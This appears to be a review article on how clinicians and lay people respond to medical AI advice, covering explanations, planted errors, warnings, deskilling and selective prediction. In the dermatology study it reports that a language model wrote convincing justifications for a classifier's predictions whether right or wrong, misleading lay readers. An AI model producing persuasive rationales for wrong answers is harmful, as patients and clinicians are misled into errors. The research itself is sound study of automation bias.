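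Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% (6.3 points) when the AI was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% (4.9 points) when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 73% of the time, so explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If the two effects stayed the same, they would cancel out for an AI that was right 44% of the time.

The researchers also inferred how accurate each student thought the AI was. A student with no idea which drug is right gives each one 20 points. If she moves to 88 points on the drug the AI recommends, she is treating the AI as 88% accurate. A similar calculation works from any starting point. Explanations raised this implied accuracy from 84% to 88% for right advice and from 76% to 79% for wrong advice. The nearly equal increases are consistent with explanations persuading students without helping them tell right advice from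 wrong.

The 6.3-point gain may overstate how much explanations helped. When the AI was right, students changed their answers about its recommended drug by an average of 34.7 points without an explanation and 37.0 with one, a difference of only 2.3 points. The students who got explanations had probably started closer to the right answer, but the measure also counts moves away from the AI's drug, so this isn't certain.

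When the AI was wrong, students who had been right before seeing its advice finished with 35.7% of their points on the right drug if they saw no explanation, and 21.3% if they saw one. When the AI was right, students who had started out wrong gained most from explanations, finishing with 88.4% of their points on the right drug if they saw one and 74.6% if they didn't.

Showing probabilities did not prevent the harm. Half the students saw a single recommendation, and half saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each. This is how accurate the students were when the AI was wrong:

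| Form of the advice | No explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% | −3.1 |
| Two options with probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% | −6.6 |

The results don't clearly support Khanna and colleagues' conclusion that probabilities make the harm worse. The two changes differ by 3.5 points with a standard error of about 3.2, so the difference could easily be chance. Students who saw both probabilities and explanations also did slightly better than those who saw a single recommendation without an explanation (11.6% against 10.4%). A fairer reading is that probabilities gave some protection and explanations removed most of it. Part of the protection may have come from the second option, which was sometimes the right drug.

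Lay people showed the same pattern in a study of skin images. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title in August 2026. Each person judged 12 images, with AI predictions that were right for ten and wrong for two. A quarter of them saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence. The others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the participants' judgements without AI:

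| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so these changes also measure agreement with the AI. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations increased agreement with right advice by 4.8 points and with wrong advice by 6.5. They still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, because ten of the 12 predictions were right. The prediction alone would have been better for an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

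Lay people also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma. The explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which can be true of unusual moles as well as melanomas. A separate classifier had made each prediction, and a language model then wrote an explanation to support it, whether or not it was right.

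A good rationale may make radiologists more likely to accept an AI's suggestion, whether it is right or wrong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports an experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 cases from chest imaging. In one arrangement, GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions and was right 76% of the time, and in the other, GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. When rationales were rated higher, readers were less likely to reject a right suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if readers accepted 80% of right suggestions and 50% of wrong ones when the rationale was poor, they would accept about 84% and 63% when it was better. Rationale quality was not randomized, so features of the cases may explain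 part of this difference.

Correct explanations do not always help. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or no AI help. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions based on clinical cases, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. Misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. No group received the AI's answer without an explanation, so the wrong advice itself may have caused part of the harm.

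The explanations nevertheless made these students more confident. EndoAI (2026) reports average confidence, on a three-point scale, of 1.42 without AI, 1.90 with correct explanations and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A doctor who is confident in a wrong answer has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague, so the error may also be harder to correct.

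### Radiologists who read a chain of thought

The most favourable result comes from a study of practising specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of experience, to diagnose 20 published cases each from a short history and at least one scan. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list, and made 2,020 assessments in all. One group had no AI, while the others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a chain of thought.

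Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The short answers averaged 63 words and could include some reasoning, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of an explanation. The 12.2-point advantage over radiologists without AI is less relevant because it combines the effect of the advice with the effect of the reasoning.

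Spitzer and colleagues attribute the improvement to radiologists' being better able to spot and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice don't support this when the comparison is with the short answer:

| Format | AI right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
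| Chain of thought | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was itself correct. For the list, "AI right" and "followed" refer to the first diagnosis.)

Radiologists overrode about 70% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the chain of thought, and 69% to 75% when they saw the short answer. They accepted right diagnoses more often with the chain of thought than with the short answer. But they followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the chain contained mistakes (94.0%) than when it didn't (90.8%). One would expect the opposite if the benefit came from checking the reasoning carefully, although the two groups contained different cases.

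The radiologists shown the chain of thought also got better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more right answer in 20 cases. If about 91% of radiologists followed that extra right answer and none would have found it without the advice, it would add 4.5 points to their average accuracy. Some would have found it anyway, so the real gain is probably smaller, but it could still be a large part of the 7.2 points.

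To separate the two effects, the researchers first adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, and the chain of thought still had a significant advantage over the short answer. They also analyzed only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, and found no significant effect. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. The second analysis makes a fairer comparison but leaves out many cases, so it could have missed a real effect.

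The clearest warning in this experiment is that radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses followed the first one most of the time when it was wrong. They did so even though the list offered alternatives, which doctors are taught to consider so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth possibility. However, the wrong advice appeared on different cases in each format, and the list's errors may have been harder to spot.

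### Primary care doctors and medical students

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, on a harder task than the one they gave lay people. Each doctor looked at 12 images of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses with the help of AI predictions, which were right about 79% of the time. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 when a written explanation was added. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation. They did on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

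Wrong advice had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, with or without an explanation, so Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their expertise as a firewall. But before they saw any AI advice, the doctors' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the images, which came without a medical history or an examination. Accuracy that low can't fall much further, and wrong advice could have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another without lowering the score.

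To compare levels of training, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. More of them were also "deferential", meaning they were right only on images the AI also got right. But this label partly measures skill. If the AI got two images wrong, a doctor who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing both and being counted as deferential.

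Written explanations did make doctors' confidence correspond more closely to how often they were right, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist, even if the explanation doesn't help her find the diagnosis. For lay people, written explanations of wrong predictions made confidence correspond less closely to accuracy.

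### What could reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement between studies may be due to chance, because good AI produces few errors to study. If clinicians accept 40% of wrong advice without explanations, a study needs about 350 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 30% with them. It needs more if each clinician makes several of those decisions. Khanna and colleagues had more than 500. Spitzer and colleagues had about 100 in the chain-of-thought group, so they could easily have missed a real improvement in how often radiologists caught errors.

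Most comparisons of people with different levels of expertise suggest that it protects against wrong advice. In the chest imaging experiment, greater expertise was associated with lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). But in the results from China, explanations hurt stronger students more than weaker ones when the AI was wrong. They lowered stronger students' accuracy by 5.9 points if the students were confident and 12.4 if they were unsure, compared with 3 to 4 points for weaker students. The stronger students started from a higher accuracy and still finished ahead, at 10% to 12.5% against 5% to 8%. Expertise may help a clinician resist a bad explanation, but none of these experiments establishes that a good explanation helps experts detect errors.

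Xu, quoted by Zewe, says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the experiment compared groups and did not test how people reasoned.

Researchers randomized only two of these factors, the explanation itself and the order of presentation. In the skin study, half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice first and later reconsidered their answers with it hidden. Among primary care doctors with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Among lay people, it was 8.4 points higher on average, which could be due to chance. Because the order was assigned at random, a difference in skill is unlikely to explain these gaps. But final accuracy was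 about the same in both orders, for both doctors and lay people.

Diagnosing first is not enough protection either. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, all the students committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, but explanations still led many of them to abandon correct answers.

The AI's accuracy also matters, because agreeing with it more readily helps only if it is right often enough. People may read explanations differently when they know that an AI is often wrong, but this is conjecture. The chest imaging experiment used a strong and a weak model, but one worked from radiologists' descriptions and the other from images, so accuracy wasn't the only difference between them.

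Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is confident, and calculate that this would increase the overall gain from 3.3 to 4.4 points. They didn't test this on new participants, and their figures give little reason to expect it to work. GPT-4o was right in 74.4% of its confident cases and 73.4% of all cases, so its confidence barely helps identify when an explanation is safe to show.

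The task may matter too, but none of these experiments gave the same people the same kind of explanation on different tasks. Lay people chose between two answers, so rejecting wrong advice automatically gave them the right one, whereas radiologists could reject wrong advice and still be wrong. The explanations were also produced differently. GPT-4 wrote its chain of thought while working out its own diagnosis, while the language model in the skin study was instructed to justify a classifier's prediction. Researchers have yet to test whether a chain of thought contains more clues to an error than a justification written for another model's prediction.

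An explanation might also work better if it names findings that the reader can check. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that gives its reasons in words and marks the relevant regions of the image. Dermatologists trusted it more than the same kind of AI without explanations, and were more confident in their diagnoses. A later experiment with similar explanations found a gain of 2.8 points in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The gain could have come from dermatologists catching more of the AI's errors or just from agreeing with it more often. None of these experiments tested directly whether checkable explanations help clinicians catch errors, which would require giving them the same wrong diagnosis with either a vague explanation or one that cites a specific finding missing from the image.

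Accurate, checkable findings can support the wrong diagnosis. In one of the chest imaging cases, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall, which the language model diagnosed as synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue. It described a well-defined nodule with uneven enhancement on the CT scan. Readers could check the scan for both features, and four out of five accepted the diagnosis. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lung. To catch the error, a reader had to consider which other tumours could have the same features.

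## How often do clinicians catch an AI's errors?

Hospitals that use medical AI usually rely on a clinician to review its output and catch its mistakes. To measure how well this works, researchers need to know where the mistakes are, so they often insert the mistakes themselves.

In a randomized trial in Pakistan, published in NEJM AI in 2026, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 75 minutes each to diagnose six written cases, with suggestions from GPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. One group received error-free suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse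 during the day. Her blood contained antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and it cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the information given to the physicians.

The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3% with the planted errors and 84.9% without them. The gap was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time with the errors and 90.5% without them.

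These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with planted errors got about 62% of the other three right (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). That isn't the share of errors they caught, because participants who didn't consult GPT-4o never saw the errors. Only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

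Everyone in the trial had taken the AI course, so the results can't show that the training made no difference, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* Untrained physicians might have done even worse. Ashoo (2026), however, concludes from the trial in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the training made no difference.

A study published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026 found a much lower figure. As Ashoo describes it, junior clinicians in simulated encounters had to spot hallucinations (statements a language model has made up) in medical information from GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, so a hospital can't assume that its staff will look harder when a mistake could kill someone. More experienced doctors might do better. The task was also harder in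 one respect than the one in Pakistan, because a doctor can reach the right diagnosis without noticing every false statement in the text.

Specialists miss errors too. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

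An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many errors. But this kind of mistake may be especially hard to catch because there is no suggestion on the screen to disagree with.

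### Is wrong advice worse when it comes from a machine?

Responding to the trial in Pakistan, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from any source has this effect. The trial can't test this claim, because it offered AI advice to both groups and had no group that received the same errors from a human colleague.

A trial with three groups of physicians could settle whether wrong advice misleads them more when it is labelled as an AI's. All three groups would get the same cases. One would get no advice, one would get wrong advice labelled as a colleague's, and one would get the same wrong advice labelled as an AI's. Suppose physicians were right 85% of the time without advice, 72% with the colleague's and 70% with the AI's (invented figures). Wrong advice would then lower accuracy by 13 points when labelled as a colleague's, and by only two more when labelled as an AI's.

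Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested two of those three groups. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants saw it labelled as an AI's and half as an experienced radiologist's. The label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labelled as an AI's, but they followed it just as often.

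In the two cases where the advice was wrong, about 28% of the radiologists got both right and about 28% got both wrong. The rest must have got one right, so radiologists were right in about half of these cases. Of the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong, so by the same calculation they were right in about 38%.

| Participants | Task | Right despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
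| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | Mammograms | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | Mammograms | 25% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | Mammograms | 46% |
| Internal and emergency physicians (Gaube and colleagues) | Chest X-rays | about 38% |
| Radiologists (Gaube and colleagues) | Chest X-rays | about 50% |
| Physicians trained in AI (Qazi) | Written cases | about 62% |

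The tasks in the table differ too much to rank anyone by the results. Wrong advice also did not cause every failure. Gaube and colleagues did not test a group without advice, and some of their X-rays were so hard that physicians did relatively badly on them even when the advice was correct.

A randomized study from October 2026 is also consistent with the reply. Internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human specialist, and they rated the two equally highly (*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, 2026).

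Doctors probably do miss a colleague's errors about as often as an AI's, though Gaube and colleagues could have failed to detect a modest difference, and their short notes on X-rays lacked the fluent argument that a language model supplies. If so, a fair assessment should compare the harm from an AI's errors with the harm from the errors of the colleagues whom doctors would otherwise ask. But this wouldn't make doctors' review any more reliable as a safeguard against the AI's errors.

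### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians can also fail to benefit from an AI that is right. The trial that made this failure famous tested GPT-4 in late 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through up to six cases with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

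The physicians may never have seen the right answers, since a physician who asks a model a poor question may get a poor answer. Sánchez notes that Goh and colleagues suggested bad prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions as possible causes, but tested none of them. Only dismissing correct suggestions is under-reliance in the strict sense.

Later trials have found better results for doctors working with a model. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a trial in Pakistan in which 58 physicians worked through six cases. Those with a language model averaged 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it averaged 42.6%. The gain was much larger than in the earlier trial, very likely in part because the unaided physicians had much more room to improve. The model alone still did better overall than physicians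 using it, but they beat it in about a third of cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that another randomized trial, which tested GPT-4 on decisions about patients' care, found a modest improvement.

These trials compare total scores, which can't show how often physicians rejected a correct AI answer. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* comes closer to showing this. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments, in which they diagnosed images from inside the ear, saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499. They switched to its diagnosis in 395 of those, and 96% of these final answers were right. They rejected its diagnosis in the other 104, and 33 of these final answers (32%) were right. Among clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis, junior residents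 did worst, with 8 right out of 48.

Clinicians accepted 379 right recommendations and rejected at most 71, the number of rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis. The AI may have been wrong in some of those cases too. When the clinician was right at first and the AI disagreed, clinicians gave up 13 right diagnoses and kept at most 33. In this study, rejecting right advice may well have led to more wrong diagnoses than accepting wrong advice did. Clinicians also abandoned 33 right diagnoses that the AI had agreed with, so wrong advice can't explain those changes.

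Clinicians can also leave the tool unopened. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) followed SHAKED, an advice system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department for four weeks. Yesil (2026) reports the figures in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had SHAKED. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours.

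Doctors also used SHAKED less as their shifts went on. Each extra hour on duty cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. A doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but doctors may also have more unfinished work late in a shift. Fatigue within a shift also can't easily explain why use fell from one week to the next, unless the shifts were getting longer. Doctors may have decided that the advice, though sound, seldom told them anything they needed. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they were choosing when it was worth using.

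### Why both failures happen

One reason clinicians miss an AI's errors is anchoring, the tendency for a first suggestion to influence later judgement. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, whereas software may show them a diagnosis first. Doctors may then look for features that fit the diagnosis and stop when they find some. Anchoring can also cause the opposite failure, in which doctors hold on to their own first impression when the AI is right, as Goh and colleagues suspected.

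Time pressure also affects both failures. Ashoo divides checking an AI's answer into three steps. The first, checking whether a cited source exists and contains the claim, is quick. The second, checking whether the model has interpreted the source correctly, takes longer because the reader has to know about things like exclusion criteria and conflicting studies. The third, judging whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient, can take about as much work as reaching a conclusion without the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output gets harder to verify. A doctor in a hurry may accept advice already on her screen, and for the same reason skip advice that she has to open another program to see.

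The rarity of errors matters for a different reason, which is that a sensible clinician should give way to a very accurate AI even when she disagrees with it. Suppose she makes yes/no decisions, is right 80% of the time on her own, and makes mistakes independently of the AI's. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is p × 0.2 / (p × 0.2 + (1 − p) × 0.8), where p is its overall accuracy:

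| AI's accuracy | Chance that it is right when she disagrees |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 43% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 96% |

The clinician should follow her own judgement when she disagrees with the AI in the top row. She should normally defer to the one in the bottom row, though she will then accept all of its errors. To catch them, she needs evidence beyond her own disagreement, such as a finding the AI didn't have or a source that turns out not to support its claim.

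Rare errors also give a clinician little practice at catching them. If she reviews 20 outputs a day from an AI that is wrong once in a hundred, she will see about one error every five-day week, and she may stop looking for them. This is a reasonable worry, but the experiments in this section hardly test it, because their AIs were wrong far more often.

Confidence may offer some protection against wrong advice, as expertise does. In one study that Jackson and colleagues found, people who were surer of their own ability were less likely to follow wrong advice. Several studies found that wrong advice left people less confident in their decisions, even if they followed it. So some clinicians who follow wrong advice have doubts about it.

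### Can clinicians lose the skill they need?

Clinicians who rely on an AI to spot abnormalities may get worse at spotting them on their own. The main evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after.

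The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one patient in 17, remained after adjustment for other measured differences.

The obvious explanation is that doctors had come to depend on the marks, but the study can't rule out others. Exposure to the software wasn't randomly assigned. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or something else in the centres may have changed with the season or over time. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. A stronger study would introduce the software in only some centres, chosen at random, and test all the doctors without it before and after.

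Even if the drop is real, patients may not be worse off when the software is on. In a randomized trial that Sánchez also reviews, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of unaided skill would hurt patients when the software is unavailable, and perhaps also when it is running but misses a growth, since the doctor then has to find it herself. Doctors can also miss more of what the software misses before they have had time to lose any skill. The breast-screening readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed when they read the same examinations with the AI on than with it off.

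### From planted errors to ordinary practice

Planting errors at random is a good way to show that wrong advice causes wrong decisions. The trial in Pakistan randomly assigned physicians to receive the altered suggestions or not, so the difference between the groups is hard to attribute to anything but those suggestions. The method can also show who is more susceptible to wrong advice.

The number of patients an AI's errors will harm can't be estimated from the detection rate alone, because it also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose clinicians stop half of all wrong answers. If the AI is wrong half the time, as it was for the group with planted errors, 250 wrong answers will get through in every 1,000 cases. If it is wrong 2% of the time, ten will get through. With the junior clinicians' detection rate of 15.8%, that ten would rise to about 17.

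The detection rate may not carry over to practice either. Clinicians who are used to a tool that is usually right may be less watchful than they would be in an experiment where many answers are wrong. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. A careful reader could have caught the ALS suggestion just by noticing that it cited a test that was not in the case, but a real model's mistake may not contain such a clue. On the other hand, doctors treating a real patient can repeat the examination, order the missing test or see that the treatment isn't working. They also have a stronger reason to get it right than someone reading a fictional case, though probably less time.

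Records from ordinary practice avoid these problems but usually lack an independent correct answer to check against. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which an AI listed possible diagnoses. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the AI's top diagnosis in 60.9%. They saw the list before choosing, so their choices can't be used to tell how often the AI was right and how often they followed it when it was wrong.

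*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial of a chatbot that helps with referrals, provides the most reassuring evidence from real patients. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than guessing, and the diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison would miss errors that doctors accepted only occasionally.

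## Which working methods improve clinicians' reliance on AI?

The physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors despite a 20-hour course on AI, so hospitals have reason to change working methods as well as training. They can attach a warning to a doubtful answer, withhold it, delay it until the clinician has made her own diagnosis, or have her check its sources. A good method leads clinicians to reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting many more of its right ones. Its benefit must also justify the time it takes.

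### Warnings about particular answers

The group behind that trial has since tested a warning in another randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, beside each recommendation, a percentage and a traffic light based on ratings by three language models.

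Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 7.6 percentage points higher with the warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the three cases with errors was about 15 points. In the earlier trial, planted errors lowered the average score across all six cases by 14 points, so the warnings may have undone roughly half of the harm. That comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

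According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each give a confidence rating for the recommendation. The traffic light would be red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. GPT-5.1 would therefore help to rate advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and its rating could change the light. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 85% and the other two models gave ratings of 80% and 84%, their average of 82% would turn the light red, but a rating of 100% from GPT-5.1 would raise the average to 88% and turn it orange.

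Even outside models are weak checks if they make the same mistakes as the AI adviser, as models trained on similar text tend to do. Suppose the adviser gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the outside models give a red light to 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. Of the 830 answers without a red light, 20 (2.4%) are wrong. But if the outside models share 60 of the 100 errors and miss those, while still catching 80% of the other 40, then 68 of the 878 answers without a red light (7.7%) are wrong. That is not much better than the 10% error rate for all answers.

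Planted errors probably made the method look better than it would in practice. The raters had to spot mistakes that researchers had written into the advice, whereas similar models are more likely to miss a mistake that GPT-5.1 makes by itself on a hard case. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure, because physicians saw both or neither.

The registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2026), a trial directory, does not list time as an outcome. Glancing at a light takes seconds, but acting on a red one means working through the case again. In the first version of the invented example, doctors would have to recheck 170 answers this way, 90 of which were right.

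### Accuracy on similar past cases

The benchmark figure alone probably does little to improve clinicians' reliance on AI. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of telling people how reliable an AI is, using a task that was not medical. The 272 participants were US adults paid to take part through the research website Prolific. They judged whether a person in California earned more than $80,000, based on details such as age, education and working hours. Each participant made 40 judgements, and the AI was right in 32 of them.

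| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. To produce the figure for similar people, the researchers trained a separate decision tree to predict where the AI went wrong. The tree sorted people into subgroups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right for the relevant subgroup.

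Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds that they would follow its advice by about a third, whether the advice was right or wrong, though the increase for wrong advice could be due to chance. A single figure gives no reason to treat one answer differently from the next. Telling them the AI's accuracy for similar people roughly doubled the odds that they would follow right advice. When the AI was wrong and this figure was suitably low, it cut the odds of following the advice by 45%. But the researchers had chosen the cases so that the figure was misleadingly high for half of the AI's errors, and in those cases it raised the odds of following wrong advice by 88%.

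*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to physicians and calls the figure for similar cases especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original data don't support that, because in those cases people who saw the figure were more likely to follow the wrong advice than people who saw only the prediction. A confidence score also made them more likely to follow it, and its effect did not differ significantly from the figure's. The figure's advantage over the prediction alone was 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so it could also be due to chance.

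Participants learned after every judgement whether they had been right. Clinicians seldom get this feedback, so they might benefit less. To display such figures, a hospital also needs enough past cases that resemble the patient and have known outcomes, and preparing the figures takes much longer than reading them.

### Letting the system decline to answer

A system can also withhold its least certain answers and leave those cases to the clinician. The share of cases it still answers is its coverage. Lower coverage should mean a lower error rate among the answers it gives, as in this invented example:

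| Cases the AI answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| The 800 it is surest of | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| The 500 it is surest of | 50% | 10 | 2% |

When an AI withholds some answers, its error rate falls partly because it leaves the hard cases to the clinician. At 80% coverage, it answers 800 of 1,000 cases and leaves her 200, on which it would have been right 70% of the time. If she accepts all the answers it gives and is right in 80% of the withheld cases, total errors fall from 100 to 80. If she is right in only 60%, they rise to 120. At ten minutes each, the 200 cases will take her about 33 hours.

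*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested withholding potentially harmful AI predictions from clinicians, using written cases of acute respiratory failure. The AI made a separate prediction for each of three possible causes, and the clinicians decided which to treat. Withholding predictions reduced the damage from automation bias overall, but clinicians more often failed to treat a condition that needed treatment. They knew that the AI had abstained, so they had no reason to read a missing prediction as a negative one. They may have been less likely to think of a condition when nothing on the screen suggested it.

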